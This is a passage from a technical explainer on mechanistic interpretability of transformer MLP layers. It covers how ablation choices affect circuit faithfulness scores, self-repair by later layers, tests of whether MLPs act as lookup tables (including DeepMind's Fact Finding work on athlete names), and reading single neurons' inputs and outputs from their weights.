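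| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The test caused the circuit's advantage. Mean ablation removed every path to the duplicate token heads except those from the second "John", so those heads could only detect that John was repeated. The circuit then always suppressed "John", which happened to be the wrong answer in every sentence. A score well above 100% is a warning sign, but this one appeared only when the researchers changed the sentences.

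*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a high score is unlikely to overstate how well someone understands a model. The result for repeated names is a counterexample, although it doesn't show how common such cases are. The paper also acknowledges that even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

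### Later layers compensate

Besides rescaling, later heads and MLP layers can make up for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributed 0.5 to that logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This can happen in two ways. A later component may start doing what the ablated one did, as the backup name mover heads do, or a later component may stop cancelling the ablated one's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP layer removes 0.7 in response. If the MLP layer no longer removes the 0.7 once the head is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.3, although no component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda call the MLP layer's removal of the 0.7 erasure, and the loss of that removal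 anti-erasure.

MLP layers are an important source of compensation for ablated attention layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, compensation restored about 70% of the logit lost after ablations of middle attention layers. Later attention layers provided more of this compensation when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had been cancelling the favoured answer.

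Rushing and Nanda traced part of this response to single neurons. They ablated a head in Llama-7B and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons involved varied between sentences. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in directions that mostly cancelled out, so the few neurons with large effects don't account for the layer's whole response.

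Self-repair can make a component's total effect smaller than its direct effect. It can also make ablating several components together reduce performance far more than the separate ablations combined. The later MLP layers in the IOI task show this second pattern, but redundancy without self-repair would also produce it. To tell whether a layer is compensating for another, one has to compare its output before and after the other is ablated.

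Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so it may also occur in modern models that don't use dropout.

#### Whether compensation is a response to ablation

Researchers still disagree about what these changes are. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later components oppose earlier ones by a fixed amount in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this opposition. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation release different amounts of opposition because they remove different amounts of the same signal. The evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models and the IOI circuit.

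*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports results that fit this account for one kind of head but fit less easily for another. In Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one by one almost eliminated the opposition from heads that suppress copying. Backup heads also contributed more after the full ablation, but not when the experiment removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them, so at least part of their response must depend on another path. Cutting a single path is therefore a useful check, but it can miss compensation that depends on several components.

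*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find missing parts of a circuit. The method removes the main circuit, then looks for components that were weak before but become important afterwards. The same approach could work for MLP layers if we ablate the known heads and then measure each layer again.

Compensation may also be part of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer on average partly reversed what the previous layer wrote. Both attention and MLP layers contributed to this correction, and its size depended on the strength of the previous layer's output. A direct effect measured at one layer in these models may therefore include a contribution that the next layer largely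 removes. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so findings from the IOI circuit about how layers interact may not apply to newer models.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation method

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any ablation test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and whole MLP layers or into neurons
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
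- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which had made a different combination of choices. When they varied these choices for the IOI circuit, its score changed substantially. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. The version closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues drew it, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

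The score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit appears to recover 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of increase on the IOI sentences. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the spread and the worst cases as well as the average.

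Their test of a circuit for naming athletes' sports, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, shows how replacement activations can introduce a wrong answer. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at roughly 33%, which is chance for the three possible sports, but resample ablation reduced it to 0%. The replacement activations always came from a sentence about a player of a different sport, so they supplied evidence for that sport. If an MLP layer contributes to the answer, resampling it in this way measures the combined effect of removing its information and adding wrong information.

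Not all of this sensitivity comes from MLP layers. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections in a model without MLP layers, its circuit for completing docstrings also scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. The direction of the effect can vary. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected docstring circuits in larger models using resample ablation and then tested them with mean ablation. Circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity seemed to increase with the share of connections removed.

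The choice of ablation method sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a task in which a model learns from examples to add one to the correct sum. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values matched to each example.

A test of a claim about MLP layers between heads should ablate connections at the token positions named in the circuit, treating the MLP layers as separate nodes. The replacement value depends on the question. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for the IOI task if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only the choice between names. An MLP layer that helps GPT-2 recognise that a name comes next could therefore matter a lot under zero ablation but hardly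 at all under mean ablation.

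## Testing whether an MLP acts as a lookup table

When ablation shows that a circuit depends on an MLP layer, researchers most often explain the layer as a lookup table, which stores a fixed output for each input and has no interpretable steps in between. Almost any layer can be described this way, so a lookup claim must be stated precisely before anyone can test it.

### What a lookup claim has to say

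A table can represent any function on a finite set of inputs. Researchers at Google DeepMind illustrate this with MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits. On those images alone, even a classifier that works well on new digits is equivalent to a list of images and answers. To be useful, a claim that an MLP acts as a lookup table must therefore specify the table's keys, such as single tokens or full names, and state that no shorter description predicts the layer's output for those keys.

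Three kinds of result would count against such a claim:

- The layer's output changes with the context although the key stays the same.
- The layer produces correct outputs for inputs that can't have occurred in training.
- Its neurons respond to properties that many inputs share, and those properties predict the output.

A circuit can handle new prompts even if one of its MLP layers acts as a lookup table. GPT-2 small completes indirect-object sentences that were not in its training data, but its first MLP might only look up a vector for "Mary" while the attention heads do the rest. Testing whether the MLP generalises therefore requires inputs that are new to that layer.

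### MLP layers as key-value memories

The lookup account owes much of its popularity to Geva and colleagues, who wrote the output of an MLP layer as

y = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i + b,

where x is the layer's input, f the nonlinear function and b a constant vector. Each neuron i has a key k_i, which is its row of the input matrix, and a value v_i, which is the vector it writes to the residual stream. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds. Earlier "neural memory" designs work in almost the same way, except that they use a softmax to make the weights on the values add up to 1.

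This equation is exact for every MLP of this type, including one that has learned modular addition, so it isn't evidence that a layer stores facts. The evidence has to come from what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of their 16-layer model. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 prefixes of training texts that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes". Higher layers had more semantic patterns, such as prefixes about television shows.

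The researchers read each value by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and taking the highest-scoring token. They compared this token with the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Some neurons had much higher match rates. For example, one in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of its top 50 texts continue with that word.

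These results show that many neurons detect recognisable patterns and that some in the upper layers promote a fitting next word. They are weaker evidence that the layer works as a lookup table. Annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a typical neuron responds to several patterns, and they saw only the texts that activated each neuron most. A typical text also activates 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron in it. The layer's output is usually a sum of hundreds of values, not a single entry.

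The description of MLP layers as lookup tables is still common. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that researchers often think of MLP layers as key-value memories, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of them. *Locas* (2026) uses the term "soft look-up table" and infers from the MLP layers' large share of parameters that they are the main place where transformers memorise. However, the share of parameters doesn't show what the layers do in a particular circuit.

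### The first MLP of GPT-2 small

The simplest key is the current token. The first MLP of GPT-2 small is a good candidate for a table keyed this way because only one attention layer comes before it. It was also the only MLP whose removal on its own ruined the indirect-object task, and researchers who work with the model have informally reported the same contrast between the first MLP and later ones more generally. They believe, with moderate confidence, that the first attention layer does little and that the first MLP's output holds most of the information about which token is present. On this view, the model's real embedding of a token is W_E's vector plus what the first MLP adds. This fits a remark in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a library used in circuit analysis, that language models often use many of their early parameters to convert tokens into a more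 convenient form.

GPT-Neo, an open model from EleutherAI, seems to divide work among its layers differently from GPT-2, even though its smallest version is about the size of GPT-2 small. Applying the unembedding to GPT-2's residual stream partway through the model often gives plausible top tokens, but in the small GPT-Neo the top tokens are very unlikely ones until the last layer. The method works better if the stream first passes through GPT-Neo's final block, which suggests that this block acts as part of the unembedding, much as GPT-2's first MLP may act as part of the embedding. Researchers have also suggested that GPT-Neo solves the indirect-object task by composing several MLP layers. These observations are informal, but they are a reason to test the first MLP in each new model.

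Ablation can't settle the matter even for GPT-2, because later components could also need the first MLP's output if it depended heavily on context.

#### Replacing the layer with one vector per token

A direct test replaces the layer with a table. For every token t, one runs the model on a large body of text and averages the MLP's output over all the places where t occurs. One then runs the model on different text, substitutes the stored average for the MLP's output at every position, and lets later layers recompute. The result needs two reference points, the loss (prediction error) of the intact model and the loss when a single overall average replaces the output everywhere:

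share recovered = (L_average − L_table) / (L_average − L_intact).

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.3, the single average gives 7.3 and the table gives 3.5. The table then recovers 3.8 / 4.0, or 95%, of what the layer contributes. A low share would mean the output depends on more than the token. A second table, with an entry for each pair of neighbouring tokens, would show how much of the gap comes from short phrases.

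Even when the share is high on ordinary text, the lookup table may miss information that matters to a particular circuit. In the indirect-object task, for example, a token average would largely remove the duplicate token heads' signal from the first MLP's output at the second "John". It is therefore worth repeating the test on the task's own sentences, replacing the output at one position at a time. If the logit difference falls when the stored vector replaces the output at the second "John", the layer was probably passing on or processing information about the repetition.

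No published study seems to have run this test on GPT-2 small. The nearest work builds the table into the model from the start. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained transformers with up to a billion parameters in which every MLP reads only the original token embedding X_0:

X_{L+1} = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN_L(X_0).

Here X_L is the residual stream entering layer L, Attn the attention layer and FFN the MLP. Since the MLPs' inputs don't include the context, one can compute their outputs once for each of about 128,000 tokens and store them. The researchers grouped tokens by which neurons they activated in the first layer and found clusters of people's names, places and punctuation marks. The MLPs mattered more for tasks that require retrieving knowledge than for those that require reasoning.

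*MemoryLLM* shows that a language model can work when all its MLPs are token tables. It doesn't show that the MLPs of an ordinary model are tables, because training with this restriction may have moved context-dependent computation into the attention layers. The restriction also lowered performance, and to close the gap, Jaiswal and colleagues built a second version in which some of the MLP parameters receive context again. *TIDE* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that later MLPs in ordinary models work as token tables. It argues that an MLP that receives only the residual stream has trouble distinguishing tokens that occur in the same syntactic context, so TIDE supplies the token's identity separately.

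### Fact Finding: looking for the entries of a table

Looking up facts about people requires a key longer than one token. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many names, and only the combination identifies the basketball player. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up such combinations. They wanted to study how neurons share work, and they chose facts because training favors packing as many of them as possible into a model's neurons.

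The model was Pythia 2.8B, for which Miller and colleagues later tested a circuit on a similar task. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it should answer "basketball". The dataset contained 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Google DeepMind's team first simplified the circuit for names of two tokens:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name's embedding to the surname's position. There it joins the surname's embedding, to which the first MLP has already contributed.
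2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport.
3. Heads in middle and late layers attend from "of" to "Jordan" and copy the sport to the output. They do so even when the prompt asks for something else about the athlete.

The five MLP layers in step 2 contain about 50,000 neurons. On a filtered set of names, this reduced model gave the right sport 86% of the time. Its input is a sum of two name vectors, and no linear map of that sum can store arbitrary facts about full names. If f is linear, then

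f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

so a high score for the two real players forces a high score for at least one of the mixed names. The layers have to use their nonlinear functions to detect that two particular tokens occur together.

#### Does each neuron recognise whole names?

The researchers began with the simplest hypothesis that lets athletes share neurons, which they called single-step detokenization. Under this hypothesis, each important neuron detects certain combinations of first name and surname on its own and writes everything the model has stored about those people. For example, a neuron could detect Michael Jordan by computing ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), which is 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise.

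If this hypothesis were right, the five MLP layers would work in parallel, without depending on each other's output. But replacing what one layer sends to another with its average clearly harmed performance, especially on paths that started at layer 2. This is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might make a fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend on that change without doing any further step of the lookup.

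The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about one person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, ablated the neurons one at a time and compared the effects across facts. A neuron's effect on one fact did little to predict its effect on another. The effects were moderately correlated only for the years of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

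The most specific test measured where the combination of names first appears. For a neuron's average activation E, the researchers computed

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname).

A neuron that outputs 2 for the full name, 1 for either half and 0 for neither scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because it just adds up the halves. One that outputs 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise scores 1. The researchers calculated this score before and after the neuron's nonlinear step, for neurons that directly affect a head that reads out the sport. In the median case, the neuron's own step accounted for only about 23% of the total. Earlier MLP layers had computed much of the combination. The researchers warned that the experiment was complex and involved many subjective choices, but all three tests gave evidence against single-step detokenization.

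#### Hash and lookup

Under their second hypothesis, early layers would turn each name into a code almost unrelated to the codes of other names, as a hash function does, and later neurons would map these codes to sports. This would solve the problem with Michael Duncan, since his code would be almost unrelated to those of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

One neuron in layer 5 looked like part of the second stage. It activates more for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Its input and output weights point in similar directions, so it partly strengthens a baseball signal that is already present. But after the researchers removed its input along three directions related to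 the sport, it still separated the athletes with a score of 83%. It probably isn't a pure baseball neuron, since on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links".

The researchers tested pure hashing, in which the early layers treat all names alike, in four ways:

| Prediction | Result | Effect on pure hashing |
|---|---|---|
| A simple linear classifier can't read the sport until the lookup layers begin | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step from layer 4 to layer 5 | Against |
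| Known and unknown names produce MLP outputs of similar size | Known names produced larger outputs, even in MLP layer 1 | Against |
| MLP outputs stop being a sum of a first-name part and a surname part | Most layers were 60–70% of the way to losing this structure | For |
| The baseball neuron can use information specific to each athlete | It scored about 60% on the part of each athlete's vector outside the span of all the others, where chance is 50% | Unclear |

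The last result is weaker than it looks. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, removing the span of 1,500 other noisy vectors may leave some of the shared direction behind, and the neuron could be responding to that.

Pure hashing is therefore false. The results fit a weaker version, in which the early layers mostly hash but also carry some information about the sport, but the researchers couldn't find a good way to refute it. They stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They recommended treating the early MLPs as a "multi-token embedding" that turns a name into a vector of facts about the person, and studying how later components use that vector.

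### The argument that memorisation has no steps to find

Google DeepMind's team then argued that this failure was to be expected. A task is pure memorisation if earlier examples don't help with new ones beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. The argument distinguishes microfeatures, which describe a single example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("the first name is George"). It runs as follows:

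1. If a macrofeature available before the lookup helped to predict the answer, a model could use it to make better guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
2. A pure memorisation task therefore has no relevant macrofeatures. Any intermediate state must represent either something irrelevant to the answer or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures.
3. A circuit explanation needs intermediate states with meanings. The only one available here is the full list of inputs and outputs.

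A neuron in such a network might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The formula "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge + …" describes it exactly, but this formula is itself a lookup table. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels. Even with complete data and no other tasks to complicate the analysis, these networks were no easier to interpret.

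The reasoning is convincing for pure memorisation, but the athlete task doesn't quite fit that definition. The surname alone predicts the sport better than chance, and a name's cultural origin may also help. The team calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb. English plurals are a clearer example, because adding "s" is usually right but a speaker has to memorise "children". A network may well represent the rule in a form that researchers can find, even if its exceptions have no further explanation.

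Step 2 also excludes features that are already part of the answer, such as "plays baseball". This exclusion matters little if the lookup happens all at once. In Pythia, however, the sport became easier to read over several layers, and the baseball neuron is in the middle of them. A partial answer is a meaningful intermediate state, so the argument does not rule out explaining how the layers build up the answer, even if nothing explains why a given name leads to baseball.

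A lack of meaningful features also doesn't rule out an explanation of how the storage is organised. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that each neuron could be a weak, independent guess at the answer, and the network could add up the guesses. More recent work has made such schemes concrete in toy networks by setting the weights by hand. In one design, each label has a set of neurons that overlaps with other labels' sets. The input weights keep all of a label's neurons inactive for every fact with that label, so any active neuron in the set counts against the label. Understanding this scheme doesn't require finding a meaning for each neuron. But at 90% accuracy, the hand-built networks stored only about a tenth as many facts as trained networks of the same size, which seem to rely on patterns of active neurons instead.

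The experiments in *Fact Finding* were also limited in practice because, with 1,500 athletes and about 50,000 neurons, many different accounts of the neurons can fit the data equally well. The failure is good evidence that the lookup has no simple description in terms of single neurons, but it can't show that no description exists.

### When "lookup table" is a good enough explanation

For a circuit that uses memorised facts, it is often reasonable to accept a lookup table as the explanation of its MLPs. The researcher should still show that the output for each key hardly depends on the surrounding text, and that replacing the output with a stored copy preserves the circuit's performance. In Pythia, the early residual stream at an athlete's name depended little on the words before the name, which supports treating the name as the key. But Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up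 The Facts*, found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up, so explaining the early MLPs doesn't explain the whole answer.

The label "lookup table" is wrong for a layer that works on inputs it can't have memorised. If a small network learns modular addition from some pairs of numbers and then adds the remaining pairs correctly, it must use something the pairs have in common. It is harder to know what was in a pretrained language model's training data, but one can build inputs that are very unlikely to have been there, such as invented names or long random numbers. If the layer's output is still useful for these inputs, the next step is to look for the properties its neurons respond to.

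A single MLP layer may both store memorised examples and implement general mechanisms. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* tries to separate the two within a model's weights by measuring how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Weights used for a memorised example affect few texts, so moving them barely changes the average loss, while moving weights used for a general mechanism changes it much more because they affect many texts. Moving weights used for a rarely used mechanism also has little effect on the average loss, so a small change suggests memorisation but still needs a test on new inputs.

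## Reading a neuron's inputs and outputs from the weights

Researchers often find out what a neuron responds to by collecting texts that activate it, but in a one-layer model they can also use the weights. They can calculate how much each token adds to the neuron's input, both directly and through each attention head, and how much the neuron then changes each logit. Only the nonlinear step in between can't be written as a table of weights.

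### Tables for one neuron

Elhage and colleagues derive these tables in an appendix to their 2021 paper. They use the same path expansion as for attention heads but stop at the MLP layer. After the attention layer, the residual stream contains the token embeddings and the output of every head. Multiplying this sum by the MLP's input matrix gives the neurons' inputs before the nonlinear function:

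a_pre = W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

The formula for a neuron's inputs is the earlier formula for the logits with W_I in place of W_U. The product W_U W_O gives each neuron's effect on the logits.

| Table | Size | Meaning of one entry |
|---|---|---|
| W_I W_E | neurons × tokens | How much the present token raises or lowers the neuron's input |
| W_I W_OV^h W_E (one per head) | neurons × tokens | How much a token does so if head h gives it all of its attention |
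| W_U W_O | tokens × neurons | How much one unit of the neuron's activation changes a token's logit |

With 12 heads and GPT-2's vocabulary, a neuron has 13 lists of about 50,000 input weights and one equally long list of output weights. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a neuron in an image network, which has separate weights for each relative position in the image, with heads taking the place of relative positions. If a head always attends to the previous token, its list gives the neuron's weights for that token. If it attends to the most recent verb, its list gives the weights for that verb, wherever it is.

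The output table is most informative for the last MLP layer, because no later component can change what that layer writes. For earlier layers, it gives only the direct effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron responds to "New York". At "York", the direct table adds 0.5 to the neuron's input. One head gives 80% of its attention to "New" and the rest to tokens whose entries in that head's table are zero. The entry for "New" is 1.375, so the head adds 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1, and the neuron's total input is 1.6.

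GeLU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. For an input of 1.6, it returns about 1.51. If the output table has an entry of 2 for " City", the neuron adds about 3.02 to that token's logit.

The contributions of 0.5 and 1.1 add up exactly before the GeLU, but not after it. Separately, they would produce outputs of about 0.35 and 0.95, which sum to 1.30. Together they produce about 1.51, so about 0.21 of the output arises only when both are present. Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* measured the same quantity for full names.

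Ablation doesn't give each path a fixed share either. Removing the head lowers the output by 1.17, and removing the direct path lowers it by 0.56. These losses add up to 1.73, which is more than the neuron's whole output. The head's effect also depends on the other heads. If a second head adds −1.5, the neuron's input falls to 0.1 and its output to 0.05. Removing the first head then lowers the output by only 0.21, although that head still contributes 1.1 to the input. Paths also interact in a model with bilinear layers, but there the output is exactly a sum of terms for pairs of paths.

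### Layer normalisation

The formula for a_pre leaves out layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights and biases. The division scales all contributions to a neuron at a given token equally, so their relative sizes don't change. But it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare, because each normalisation step divides by a different number.

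The divisor also depends on parts of the residual stream that the neuron doesn't read. Suppose the contributions in the example were 1.0 and 2.2 before division by 2, and another head writes a long vector at right angles to the neuron's input weights. That head's entry in the neuron's table is zero, but if its vector doubles the divisor to 4, the neuron's input falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and its output from 1.51 to 0.63. Anyone using these tables on a real text should therefore record the divisor along with the attention patterns.

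The same problem affects the output table. A neuron with small entries for every token can still make all the logits smaller by lengthening the final vector, which makes the model less certain of its prediction.

### The "an" neuron

The neuron for "an" that Olah listed among the exceptions to polysemanticity is a good test of the output table. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied how the model chooses between "a" and "an", since the choice depends on a word it has not yet produced. They gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that described someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model predicted " an" with a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", it predicted " a".

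They then ran the model on the lemon prompt and restored activations from the apple prompt one at a time. Restoring the output of MLP layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference between " an" and " a". Restoring only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so the layer's other neurons together contributed nothing useful on this prompt.

This result came from a single prompt, which they chose after failing to find a suitable one for GPT-2 small, so they also ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at activations above 10 it almost always was. The model ranked " an" first only 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times.

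The weights explain how the neuron has this effect. Its entry for " an" in the output table is larger than any other neuron's, and larger than its own entry for any other token. It also has large entries for "An", " An" and "an". In effect, the neuron adds the vector for " an" to the residual stream.

A large entry isn't always enough to identify what a neuron predicts. Miller and Neo looked for tokens whose highest-scoring neuron stood far above the rest, and found such a neuron for " though". But that neuron also predicts " however", and its activation was a much noisier indicator of whether " though" would be the top prediction. When they instead required each neuron and token to be the other's best match, the five clearest pairs all showed strong correlations. But they warn that other neurons or attention heads may predict the same token, and that later layers may cancel a neuron's output.

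They learned much less about the input side. In the discussion below their post, they report comparing the residual stream with the neuron's input weights after each layer. The stream began to match those weights around layer 16, but no single layer produced most of the match. The neuron's input and output weights both point roughly towards " an", so the neuron at least partly strengthens a signal that earlier layers have already produced. Finding it therefore explains a late step in the choice of "an", but not how the model computes that "an" is needed.

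### Heads that activate next-token neurons

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied which heads activate such neurons. They measured a version of the formula's head terms by running the model on a text and taking the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights. A large positive result means the head raises the neuron's input.

In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they chose the 40 neurons whose output weights best matched a single token. For each neuron, they kept the 20 of 10,000 prompts that activated it most, then shortened each prompt as far as they could without losing more than 20% of the neuron's activation. They called a head active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

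Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activated the "as" neuron after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". A neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and from another in phrases like "passport number". Different heads can therefore activate the same next-token neuron in different contexts that call for the same word.

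It is less clear how often these contexts have a simple description. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use the description to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts. The average score was 0.575. They describe the score as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but their formula gives the share of "active" and "inactive" predictions that were correct. Guessing would score about 0.5 under either definition. GPT-4 did especially badly with heads that responded to repeated phrases, so some of the low scores may reflect its limits as an explainer.

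Neo and colleagues also ablated the heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active. This difference was highly significant in all three GPT-2 models tested, but the drop was small. They suggest that similar heads or backup heads may have made up for the loss. The test measured only the token's probability, so it doesn't show that the effect passed through the neuron. The head could have raised the token's logit directly or through other neurons. To separate these routes, one could ablate the head while holding the neuron at its original activation.

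### Neurons that erase what earlier layers wrote

Comparing a neuron's input weights with its output weights can also suggest what it does. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they detect a direction in the residual stream and write its negative. They suggested that such neurons clear space for later layers. Space is limited because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

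Suppose the residual vector has a component of 2 along some direction. A neuron with input weights of length 1 along that direction has an activation of GeLU(2), or about 1.95. If its output weights are the exact negative of its input weights, it reduces the component to about 0.05. If the component is −2, the neuron writes almost nothing, so erasing both positive and negative components takes two neurons. Elhage and colleagues described their evidence as hints and noted that such neurons might delete information only in some cases.

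#### Gated neurons

Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the residual stream twice. The neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the stream, where Swish is a smooth function similar to GeLU. Path expansion works for both readings, so every neuron has two sets of input tables. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it can therefore add w_out or subtract it.

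Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified every MLP neuron in 12 models by the cosine similarities between its three weight vectors. A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In an enrichment neuron, w_in and w_out have a cosine above 0.5, so the neuron strengthens what it detects. In a depletion neuron, the cosine is below −0.5. Gerstner and Schütze call either type conditional if the gate reads a different direction from w_in.

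In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they also read, rising to 50% in layers 7–11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in early layers and negative in the last layers, which suggests that the last layers remove more of what they detect. Earlier work on GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in early layers, so a finding about erasure in GPT-2 may not apply to a gated model.

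The gate and input weights were usually nearly orthogonal, but two orthogonal weight vectors can still help detect the same direction, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two weight vectors activates strongly and positively only when both coordinates are positive, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely than a neuron that reads one direction twice.

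These classes describe the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations to test what the neurons do in the model. Few neurons came close to a cosine of 1 or −1, so even an enrichment neuron usually adds something new. It might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

#### A neuron that contradicts its weights

One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows why the weights need checking against activations. Its output weights point towards "again", while its gate and input weights point away from it. Because the gate and input weights are similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the values computed from them to usually have the same sign, which would make the neuron's activation positive.

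*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) checked this on about 20 million tokens. In 67.7% of cases, the gate reading was positive and the input reading negative, so the neuron lowered the logit of "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.34%, both readings were negative. Swish turns a negative gate reading into a small negative number, so its product with the input reading was positive and the neuron raised the logit of "again". In the strongest of these cases, "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once".

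A neuron classified from its weights as removing a direction can therefore also strengthen it. This behaviour would not have appeared in a list of the neuron's largest activations, because it occurred only at activations up to 1.58, while the full range was −5.12 to 3.48. But this is only one neuron, and the researchers picked it from a group they expected to be easy to interpret.

### Large weights that don't matter

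Even in a one-layer model, the largest entries in a table may have little effect on what the model does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a model with 2.9 million parameters. In the model's direct table from present to next tokens, the largest entry for "IN" is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The entry can only make predictions worse, but it rarely matters because other paths outweigh it.

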